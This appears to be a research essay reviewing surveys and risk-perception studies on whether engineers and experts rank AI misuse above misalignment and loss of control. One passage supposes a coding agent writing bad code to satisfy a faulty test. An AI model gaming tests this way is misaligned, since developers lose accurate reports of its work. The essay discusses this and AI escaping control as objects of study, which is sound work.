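The AI section of the 2025 survey had no question about ethics or risks to society, but it did ask about AI agents, which Stack Overflow defined as software that can operate with little or no direct human intervention. In Stack Overflow (2025), 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide, and 81% had concerns about the security and privacy of data. The survey had no statement about agents doing something their users never wanted, although autonomous agents are the kind of system that might do this.

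The other answers from 2025 are similar. The most common frustration with AI tools, which 66% reported, was output that is almost right. About 19,000 respondents, more than for any other task, said they didn't plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where errors can take down a live service.

By 2026 developers used AI much more but still kept it away from the riskiest work. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI mainly had it write code in areas they already knew, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The overview in Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, but only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

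The overview also reports that the share of developers with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year. Much of that jump may come from a change in the question. In 2025 developers rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools, whereas the 87% includes people who trust AI "for low-risk work tasks only". Many of those people might have said in 2025 that they somewhat distrusted AI tools.

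Most of the problems these developers describe would count as mistakes in Shah and colleagues' scheme. But developers who complain about accuracy may sometimes be describing misalignment without knowing it. When a coding agent writes bad code to satisfy a faulty test, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent failed to find the right answer or knew it and wrote something else. In a survey, the developer would report either case as a concern about accuracy.

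### Who answers developer surveys

Stack Overflow's samples are huge, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the respondents chose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. About a quarter of the 2018 respondents were students, and three quarters of the professionals were under 35, according to Stack Overflow. People who still visit the site in 2026, when many programmers ask a chatbot instead, may also differ from those who have stopped.

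For its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025. It weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and use of its own products to correct for overrepresented groups, though it acknowledges that its customers may have been more likely to respond. A sample like this would be good for asking developers directly how they compare misuse with misalignment.

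The question's format would matter too. In the developer survey described in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the researchers shuffled the options for each respondent so that the same one didn't always appear first, and let people choose no more than three so that they couldn't tick everything. A similar list could include deliberate misuse, careless use, mistakes and misalignment.

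Surveys of other technical staff have often asked about matters closer to their jobs. In one by Topcoder, a network of IT professionals, 80% of 500 respondents wanted governments to help prepare workers for AI, according to Computer Weekly. In a February 2026 survey of more than 1,500 security leaders by the cybersecurity company Darktrace, 96% agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers are using AI to launch new kinds of attack in volumes that overwhelm security teams. Someone who deals with such attacks every week has good reason to think of misuse first, but neither result shows how respondents rank misuse against misalignment.

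### National security specialists put misuse first

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to asking for that comparison. As Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report, the institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. These four options appeared most often in their top threes:

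1. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons (72%).
2. Automated disinformation and manipulation of narratives (51%).
3. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems (39%).
4. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems (39%, level with the third).

Misuse clearly leads here, and the second option is also mostly misuse. The fourth option is a form of loss of control, though not necessarily caused by misalignment. Any separate option for AI acting against its operators must have drawn less than 39%.

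The question's wording favoured misuse. National security largely means defending a country against its enemies, so people asked about threats to it are likely to think of what enemies might do. Every respondent also saw the options in the same order, which may have helped the ones near the top.

Few of the respondents look like technically literate non-specialists. Of the 111, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the sample included former under secretaries and retired generals. Technology or technology policy was an area of expertise for 55%, but that category could include both engineers and lawyers who draft rules for AI. Only 16% listed cybersecurity. Almost all (93%) had worked in some form on AI policy, risk or strategy, so most knew far more about AI debates than a typical software developer would.

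### The same people take loss of control seriously

The respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, but 87% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, which is more than 90 people if nearly everyone answered.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't explain these answers. Among respondents, 80% forecast AGI-like systems by 2035. Like many of the AI researchers in the London survey, they could expect very capable AI and still name something else as the greatest threat.

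The sample probably overstates how much security officials in general worry about loss of control. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and recommendations from them, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say is likely to overrepresent those who care about AI policy. Their funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a bias makes the 87% less convincing but strengthens the evidence for misuse's lead, because people already concerned about advanced AI should have been more likely than most to put loss of control first.

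Some accounts of the survey overstate its result. The summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33% was the median probability they gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. A median of 33% means at least half of them thought it less likely than not.

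The respondents were far less worried about catastrophe. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

A respondent who gives a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years and a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 is implying that at most about 6% of cases of lost control would lead to one by then, even if loss of control caused every catastrophe. That view is coherent, but it is far from the safety researcher's fear that a system beyond correction could lead to human extinction. The respondent may instead have been thinking of something milder, such as an agent that operates uncontrolled on a company's network for a week. The institute's summary page says the question was about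 AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which would rule out the milder reading, but the full report omits this condition when it gives the results.

Another much-quoted figure is that 61% judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept, but it covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% in the same range. The question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, so the 61% could include someone whose main fear was a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

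It is unclear how many respondents worried about misalignment in particular. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in one place that most people who wrote comments on AI timelines and control thought the security community took misalignment and the loss of human oversight too lightly, but elsewhere they attribute much the same concern to "a smaller but insistent group". Several others rejected the idea of AGI as a guide to policy, and some of them blamed AI companies for using it to attract investment.

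### The ranking changes when the system is their own

The same specialists gave different answers about AI in their own country's armed forces. Their top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage, which 62% put in their top three. Lethal autonomous weapons acting without human authorisation came second, and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

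For nuclear weapons systems, a subset of 42 people mostly feared bad machine judgement and people trusting it too much. Sixty-two percent ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three concerns, and the same share included the tendency to defer to a machine under time pressure. In their comments, they most feared an accidental launch or escalation, such as one set off by a false warning.

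A separate group of 42 respondents, probably the closest in this survey to technical staff, answered questions about cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, although such experts made up only 16% of the full sample, or about 18 people. Of AI's cyber capabilities, the group was most concerned about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which 52% rated a critical risk. One respondent said AI systems won't break security but will be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps" that most organisations already have.

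No one in this group was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and 28% were somewhat confident. Nearly half gave the typical engineer's answer that it would depend entirely on how the system was built. They were treating loss of control as a design problem that good engineering might or might not solve.

Security specialists seem to associate an adversary's AI with misuse and their own AI with failure. Developers fit this pattern, since they worry about accuracy when asked about tools they use themselves. The surveys weren't designed to test for this pattern, and the wording of each question could account for much of the difference. But if the pattern is real, a question about "AI" in general will tend to make misuse look more important, because people are free to imagine somebody else's AI.

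### What follows for engineers

The best-supported claim about developers is that most worry about errors in the AI tools they use. Stack Overflow's results don't directly support the claim that they rank misuse above misalignment. The 2018 survey even gives some reason to doubt that developers dismiss the dangers of superhuman AI, although they answered it almost five years before ChatGPT came out and may have changed their minds in either direction.

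These surveys contain almost no evidence about engineers outside software. Stack Overflow's 2018 respondents included people with degrees in fields such as civil or mechanical engineering, but they took part because they write code, and more than 60% of the university-educated professionals had studied computing. A structural engineer who has never used a coding agent could have quite different views about how machines fail.

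It's still reasonable to guess that engineers would put misuse first if asked, because AI researchers and national security specialists both do, and they have little in common professionally. The size of the gap is harder to guess, since it varies with the question even among AI researchers. Putting misuse first also wouldn't mean that engineers consider misalignment impossible. Most of the security specialists who put misuse first also gave AI a substantial chance of escaping human control.

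## Does technical knowledge produce the ranking?

Technical knowledge is probably not the main reason technical people rank misuse first, because people without it give similar answers when they rate a list of harms. In an October 2025 study, Americans worried most about AI misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth of sixteen concerns. AI researchers differ from the public more in how much good they expect from AI than in which harms they expect.

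The evidence is mixed. When Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people who saw high risks in AI to explain why, more of them mentioned people's ability to control AI than crime and other malicious uses. None of these surveys compares engineers with otherwise similar people without technical training.

### What the public worries about

The October 2025 study comes from Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The top three scored clearly higher than all the others except job losses, which came fourth. Autonomous weapons came sixth, and people giving more and more control to AI came seventh.

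The longer description of the superintelligence item, which half the participants read, covers both misalignment (a superintelligence that nobody can control) and misuse (one person using a superintelligence to control the world). The item's average rating was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question doesn't separate misalignment from misuse either, but the result suggests that most Americans take an AI catastrophe seriously, even if scams worry them more.

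In the Clearer Thinking study, the ratings for every pair of concerns were also positively correlated, at 0.48 on average, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A participant who worried more than others about scams was therefore likely to worry more about superintelligence too. Among the public, at least, fear of misuse doesn't seem to replace fear of AI itself.

The British public, too, had chosen the same top three harms from a list as the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

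### When Americans explain the risk themselves

In June 2025 Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults, of whom 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) groups this group's explanations into categories. The most common was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by harm to accurate information (18%), concern about people's ability to control AI (17%) and use for nefarious purposes, including crime (11%).

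Pew's control category covers more than AI systems acting on their own. The published example comes from a man who thinks society will be too slow to regulate AI. Some of the 18% who mentioned accurate information were presumably thinking of propagandists and forgers, and their answers would add to the total for misuse. These figures therefore may not show that ordinary people fear loss of control more than misuse, or that technical training reverses the order.

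Regrouping the London survey's codes to resemble Pew's shrinks the difference between the public and AI researchers. The codes for alignment and control, regulation, lack of human oversight, existential risk and disempowerment total 14.3%, compared with 11.5% for deliberate misuse. These figures are close to Pew's 17% and 11%, and in the same order.

This match is rough. Some answers count twice, and the regulation code includes complaints about too much regulation. The regrouping also leaves out the ambiguous London code for "misuse", and adding it back puts misuse ahead again. Pew's percentages cover only people who rated the risks as high. Even so, differences in how two teams sorted the answers could entirely explain the apparent disagreement between researchers and the public.

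### Eighteen risks, rated by voters and researchers

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by putting the same questions to both groups. Its October 2023 survey covered 118 researchers with recent papers at the three leading machine learning conferences and 396 registered US voters. Participants rated 18 risks on separate sliders for how likely each was in the next decade or two and how much it would affect society, from negligible to catastrophic.

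The study covered three misuse risks: a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon made using AI, a terrorist attack with autonomous AI weapons, and major cyberattacks. It also covered three existential risks: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which AI takes over from the world's governments. The dystopia is the closest to misalignment, and the question about extinction didn't specify a cause.

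Voters rated the risks overall as more likely and more damaging than researchers did, and the gap on both measures was especially large for misuse. If technical training made people focus on misuse, researchers should have singled it out more than voters did.

But voters also thought existential risks were likelier than researchers did, by 0.66 on the study's statistical scale. This is about twice the difference in how likely the groups thought misuse was (0.32). Whether researchers lean towards misuse therefore depends on the measure. Misuse is further ahead of existential risk in likelihood among researchers than among voters, but voters give misuse more weight on impact. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than other kinds of risk but much more damaging.

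The two samples also differed in much more than technical knowledge. The researchers came from around the world, while the voters were all American. Men made up 84% of the researchers and about half of the voters, and the researchers were younger, with an average age of 32 compared with 44. Gruetzemacher and colleagues weighted the voters to represent the US electorate, but that doesn't make them comparable to the researchers. Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers emailed completed the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the researchers were complacent or the voters alarmist.

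### Researchers expect more good from AI

Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 2,200 US-based scientists who had published on AI how likely various consequences were. Bao compared their answers with those of 2,700 US adults whom Bao, Krause and colleagues had surveyed in early 2020 for *Whose AI?* These are the average ratings of five possible harms, where 1 means "not at all likely" and 7 means "certain":

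| AI will... | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| worsen societal inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Scientists and the public gave the harms nearly the same ratings and ranked them in nearly the same order. They differed much more on the benefits. For example, scientists rated the chance that AI will strengthen the US economy at 5.2, and the public rated it at 3.7. Misalignment was not among the harms, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

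Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a version of this study in 2025. About 41% of AI scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise those results and found a similar gap in their own survey. Fewer than 1% of AI researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the British public had said so in an earlier survey.

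Pew Research Center compared the views of AI experts and the US public in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts as experts people living in the US who had written for or presented at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that 70% of these experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. Experts were less likely than the public to be highly concerned about job losses (25% compared with 56%) and the loss of human connection (37% compared with 57%).

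This suggests one way expertise could move misuse up the ranking without making anyone more afraid of it. About two thirds of the experts were highly concerned about AI being used to impersonate people. The public was more worried about this, but it was also very worried about jobs. Experts worry less about job losses, which leaves impersonation and false information at the top of their list. That may be because they feel their own jobs are safe, rather than because of their technical knowledge. Pew reports no question about misalignment, so the survey can't show whether experts worry less about that too.

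Technical people are sometimes more worried about AI than the public. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked the US public and a group of technology experts about AI's likely effects by 2040. Privacy was the top concern for both groups. On wealth inequality, 70% of the experts expected more harm than good, compared with 37% of the public. The experts weren't a scientific sample, so their percentages don't represent any wider group.

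### The certainty trough

Engineers who use AI but don't build it might differ from both AI researchers and the public. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that people one step removed from making a technology are more certain about it than its makers. He called this the certainty trough.

Suppose a missile programme reports how close to its target a warhead will land. The guidance engineers can think of many ways for the figure to be wrong, because they know which test flights they relied on and that a wartime missile would fly an untested route, over regions where gravity differs slightly. Officers and officials in the same programme know the figure but little about how it was produced. They trust the engineers and have plans that rely on the missile, so they tend to be the most certain. People further away who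 oppose the programme or favour a rival technology, such as bomber aircraft, also doubt the figure. Uncertainty is therefore high among the people closest to the work, lower among committed users and higher again among outsiders.

MacKenzie drew this curve to summarise his interviews and documents, not to plot measured uncertainty, and later evidence is mixed. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen examined the idea in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), drawing on fieldwork among climate scientists. She found that model builders weren't reliably the most uncertain about their models. Some had invested too much in them to dwell on the flaws, and scientists who worked with observations could be sharper critics. It was also hard to say who counted as a builder, because a climate model has many authors and each takes the others' parts partly on trust.

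An engineer who builds products on a commercial AI model, but has never trained one, resembles MacKenzie's committed user. The trough predicts that this engineer will be more certain than an AI researcher about what the technology can and can't do, but it doesn't predict what the engineer will be certain of. An engineer who starts from the belief that software only does what people tell it to do might dismiss misalignment, which would leave misuse as the obvious danger. A developer who has watched a coding agent delete the wrong files could be equally sure that AI is unreliable.

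Many developers may not be in MacKenzie's certainty trough. The users he placed there were committed to the missile, whereas only 6.6% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI's output for many tasks. Most AI researchers are also hard to place, because they often work with models that others trained.

None of these surveys tests the prediction for AI. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support a similar idea, that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their evidence is that researchers' opinions are more varied than public debate suggests. But researchers can disagree with each other without being uncertain themselves, and the published analysis doesn't compare people at different distances from AI. The survey asked how much each respondent's job involved AI. Most answered "mostly", but 20% answered "somewhat"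 and 4.7% "slightly", so the existing data may allow this comparison.

For Pew, McClain and colleagues found that 9% of AI experts were unsure whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them, compared with 33% of the public. The experts seem more certain, but the comparison leaves out the engineers in the middle, whom the trough is supposed to describe. Many members of the public may also have been unsure because they hadn't thought about the question, rather than because they had the informed doubt that MacKenzie attributed to missile engineers.

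### Does scientific literacy polarise people?

Another possibility is that technical ability makes people better at defending what their group already believes. The best-known evidence comes from *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, a 2012 study by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues. It tested whether people worry less about climate change because they don't understand the science.

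Kahan's team tested about 1,500 US adults on scientific knowledge and numerical reasoning, and asked about their values. They compared people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom with people who favour equality and collective action. Higher scores went with more concern among the egalitarians but less among the hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers. If ignorance were the problem, concern should have risen with scores in both groups.

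Kahan's explanation is that holding the wrong view on a contested issue can hurt people's standing among their friends, while one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. People therefore have a reason to use their skills to defend their group's view. In a later experiment, Kahan's team showed people a table of invented results that was easy to misread. People who were good at math usually read it correctly when it was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics.

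Critics have questioned both the explanation and the result. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that well-informed people on each side may start from different beliefs because they have read different things. It can be sensible to doubt evidence that contradicts what one has good reason to believe, even without loyalty to a group. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the gun-control experiment on a large scale in 2021, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, and didn't find good evidence that skill with numbers increased the bias.

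Knowledge seems to go with polarisation mainly on topics where political or religious groups have already taken sides. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that more knowledgeable Americans were more polarised over climate change, evolution and stem cell research, but found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

They had only partly done so for AI when these surveys took place. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* uses data from 2023 to 2025 and finds that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists are less politicised. In the Clearer Thinking study, political views didn't predict overall concern about AI. Among the AI scientists Bao surveyed, however, more conservative respondents saw somewhat lower risks.

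The political divide found among experts but not among the public is weak evidence for Kahan's theory, even though the theory might predict it. The two studies used different questions, three years apart, and the effect among scientists was small. Neither study tested whether politics matters more as knowledge increases. Even if it does, polarisation would explain why technical people disagree with one another about AI, not why many of them might share a ranking.

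### Sex, age and field

Most AI researchers are men, and men tend to be less worried about AI than women. Some of what looks like an effect of expertise could therefore be an effect of sex. Pew's figures, which McClain and colleagues break down by sex, allow a simple check:

| Feeling about AI in daily life | Expert men | Men in the public | Expert women | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
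| More excited than concerned | 53% | 15% | 30% | 7% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 46% | 24% | 55% |

Experts are far less worried than non-experts of the same sex, so sex can't explain most of the gap. A mostly male sample will still make experts look less worried than a balanced one would.

Sex has less influence on the fear of misuse. Among Pew's experts, women were more concerned than men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but both were similarly concerned about impersonation, the clearest case of deliberate misuse on the list. In the London survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. A group with more women might therefore rank bias higher, but it's not clear that it would rank misuse differently relative to misalignment.

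Age seems to matter less in these studies. Older AI scientists saw slightly lower risks in Bao's survey, but neither age nor education predicted concern in the Clearer Thinking study. All the personal characteristics in that study, including sex, politics, income and religion, together explained only 8% of the variation in people's overall concern.

Bao also compared scientific fields, which provides rare data on engineers. After adjusting for age, sex, politics and the news people followed, Bao found that the 506 people in engineering, geoscience, mathematics and physics saw about as much risk in AI as the computer scientists did. But all of them had published research related to AI, so they are more like AI researchers than like ordinary civil or mechanical engineers.

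### Knowing machine learning and knowing the safety arguments

"Technical knowledge" can mean experience with AI tools, an understanding of how models are trained, or familiarity with the arguments about misalignment, and a person can have one without the others. A developer may use AI tools all day without knowing how training works, and a machine learning researcher may never have read an argument about misalignment. A philosopher might know those arguments well but be unable to train a model.

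The Clearer Thinking study found no relationship between knowledge of AI and concern, but it relied on participants' ratings of their own knowledge, which mix these kinds of knowledge. Of the 403 participants, 300 claimed at least moderate knowledge, and only 10 called themselves experts. The result is therefore some evidence about people who follow AI casually, but very little about engineers.

Knowledge of machine learning by itself doesn't seem to make people worry about misalignment. In Field's survey, AI academics were much more likely than AI safety researchers to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. Both groups work on AI, but they differ partly in how familiar they are with the safety arguments. But people who already worry about misalignment are more likely to become safety researchers, so the arguments may not have caused the difference in opinion.

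Clearer Thinking's study included a small experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning what participants read. Half saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description included a short version of the argument from instrumental convergence. Those who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That figure is an average across all 16 concerns, so the effect on concern about superintelligence could be larger.

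## What does risk perception research predict?

The best-known theory of risk perception seems to predict that people will rank misalignment above misuse. According to the theory, hazards seem riskier when people dread them and don't understand them, which describes a misaligned AI better than a scam. Newer studies find that not understanding a hazard does little to make it seem risky, and may even make it seem safer, which partly explains why the actual ranking is the reverse. Research on memory and blame also suggests that misuse would rank first, because examples of it come to mind easily and people tend to judge harm as worse when somebody meant it.

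Psychologists have tested these ideas mostly on the general public and on hazards other than AI, so applying them to engineers takes some guesswork.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon wanted to know why people tolerate some dangers and demand protection from others that kill fewer people. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Those who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twenty times as risky scored 200.

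Everyone also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales covered how voluntary, immediate, controllable and new the risk was, and how well scientists and the people exposed understood it. They also covered whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, how much dread it aroused, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Explaining perceived risk through ratings of such qualities is called the psychometric paradigm.

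Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people tended to see involuntary risks as new, poorly understood and hard to control. The psychologists used factor analysis to reduce the overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, two of which captured about 80% of the variation. Researchers later called these two *dread* and *unknown*. A hazard is high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unknown if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

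Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) mapped 81 hazards on these two dimensions. Nuclear reactor accidents were near the extreme on both, and bicycles were low on both. Handguns were dreaded but well understood, and microwave ovens were the reverse. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study by the same group, had already found nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people judged them far more familiar and less dreadful.

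In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The 30 hazards came out in much the same order of risk (a correlation of 0.83), and two similar factors emerged. But controllability, which had been associated mostly with the unknown factor in 1978, was now associated with dread. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), control and voluntariness formed a third factor for half the risks. The paradigm therefore can't predict exactly how much fear a lack of control should add, although lack of control is central to the case that misalignment is dangerous.

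### Why misalignment ought to frighten people

Misalignment should score high on both factors in risk perception research, unknown risk and dread risk. It is new and hard to observe, people might be unable to correct it, and the worst outcome would be extinction.

According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people tend to fear a risk more when it is hard to understand, and invisibility adds to the fear. If so, misalignment should frighten people more than phishing. But Americans in the Clearer Thinking study ranked superintelligence thirteenth out of sixteen concerns, and AI researchers named misuse far more often than misalignment.

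Fox-Glassman and Weber's results cast doubt on the claim that people fear what they don't understand. In their statistical model, each extra unit of dread raised a hazard's perceived risk by about 4.4 points, while each extra unit on the unknown factor lowered it by about 4.5. A hazard two units above average on both would score 35.1, almost the same as the 35.3 for a hazard average on both. If misalignment behaved like the hazards in their study, its unfamiliarity would cancel out the effect of dread.

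People may not perceive AI misalignment the way they perceive the hazards on the list. Food colouring and preservatives were among the least understood items, but few people expect to die from either. Nuclear power was both mysterious and dreaded in 1978, but by 2013 it had fallen to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor. The list therefore had no good example of a hazard that people barely understand and that could kill everyone.

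Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the paradigm to digital hazards. They surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, of whom 156 worked in IT. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7 for the whole sample:

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
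| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least understood hazard, and people dreaded it slightly more than phishing, yet they rated it much less risky. People who dreaded generative AI more also tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unknown it seemed to them had almost no correlation with their risk ratings (−0.05).

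These ratings don't compare misuse with misalignment. The four items rated riskiest are all crimes or tools for committing them, whereas the questionnaire introduced generative AI as software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text and images, so many participants may have been thinking of a useful product. The averages also combine IT workers with everyone else.

### How experts judge risk

Technical people might not judge risk by dread at all. In *Rating the Risks*, professional risk assessors' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. They closely followed estimates of annual deaths from each hazard, which the researchers had found for 25 of the 30 items. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein conclude in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that some conflicts over risk arise because experts and laypeople mean different things by the word.

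If engineers think the same way, their ranking will depend on where they get the number of deaths. An engineer who counts only recorded deaths has no statistics for misalignment and may treat the risk as zero. Another might start from the AI Impacts survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment and rank misalignment far above fraud. For nuclear power, experts could at least use calculations of how reactors might fail, although these rested on uncertain inferences.

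The evidence about experts is also limited. The 1979 study included only 15 experts, and they assessed risks for a living, which most engineers don't. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of experts and laypeople in 2001 and found little solid evidence that the two groups judge risk differently.

### Can people dread something they don't believe in?

Dread may matter only once people believe a hazard is real. On the severity scale, people rate how likely a mishap is to be fatal if it happens, so they can give misalignment the top score without expecting it ever to occur. The voters and AI researchers whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed similarly rated existential risks as more damaging but less likely than other risks.

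But people can fear a disaster that has never happened. *Rating the Risks* asked how many people nuclear power would kill if the next year were disastrous. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year. Genetic engineering caused similar alarm in the 1970s. Scientists held back from some experiments because of hypothetical dangers, and frightening scenarios then received wide publicity.

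Nuclear power and engineered bacteria both resembled something people already knew to be deadly. According to Slovic and colleagues, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggested that the similarity between nuclear power and nuclear war fuelled much of the debate about reactors. Engineered bacteria bring disease to mind. The most familiar comparison for misalignment is a robot from a film, which may make the danger seem less real. If so, people need a believable comparison to fear a kind of disaster they haven't seen.

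The following ratings are invented to show how much depends on belief and on the unknown factor. They compare an AI that picks targets for an army, as people living near the fighting might see it, with a highly capable future AI that pursues a wrong goal and resists correction. Higher numbers are worse.

| Quality | Factor | AI targeting system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | dread | 7 | 6 |
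| Uncontrollable | dread | 6 | 7 |
| Kills many at once | dread | 4 | 7 |
| Arouses gut-level dread | dread | 6 | 4 |
| Fatal when it goes wrong | dread | 7 | 6 |
| **Average dread** | | **6.0** | **6.0** |
| Delayed | unknown | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown to those exposed | unknown | 3 | 6 |
| Unknown to science | unknown | 3 | 6 |
| New | unknown | 5 | 6 |
| **Average unknown** | | **3.0** | **6.0** |

The misaligned system and the targeting system score the same on dread. If unfamiliarity adds to fear, the misaligned system should seem worse, but if unfamiliarity reduces perceived risk, as it did in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, the targeting system should seem worse. None of the nine scales measures whether a hazard already exists. Armies already use AI to help pick targets, while the misaligned system is still a prediction. A person who gives that prediction a one in ten chance of coming true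 could reasonably worry more about the targeting system, whichever effect unfamiliarity has.

### Examples that come to mind

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called *availability*. In one experiment, participants listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of the 99 people who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants, who tried to recall the names, remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

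Later experiments have repeated this result, but a better-known one from the same paper has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as K are more common as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, which is wrong for the five letters tested. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider set of letters in German and found that people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, and that availability predicted those estimates poorly.

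Availability also seems to affect judgements of danger. When the Oregon psychologists asked people how often 41 causes of death occurred, participants judged homicide about as common as death from stroke, though strokes killed roughly eleven times as many Americans. Murders are much more likely to make the news. Fox-Glassman and Weber think recent news may also have influenced their participants, whom they surveyed weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. These participants were much more likely than those in 1978 to see private flying and handguns as killing many people at once.

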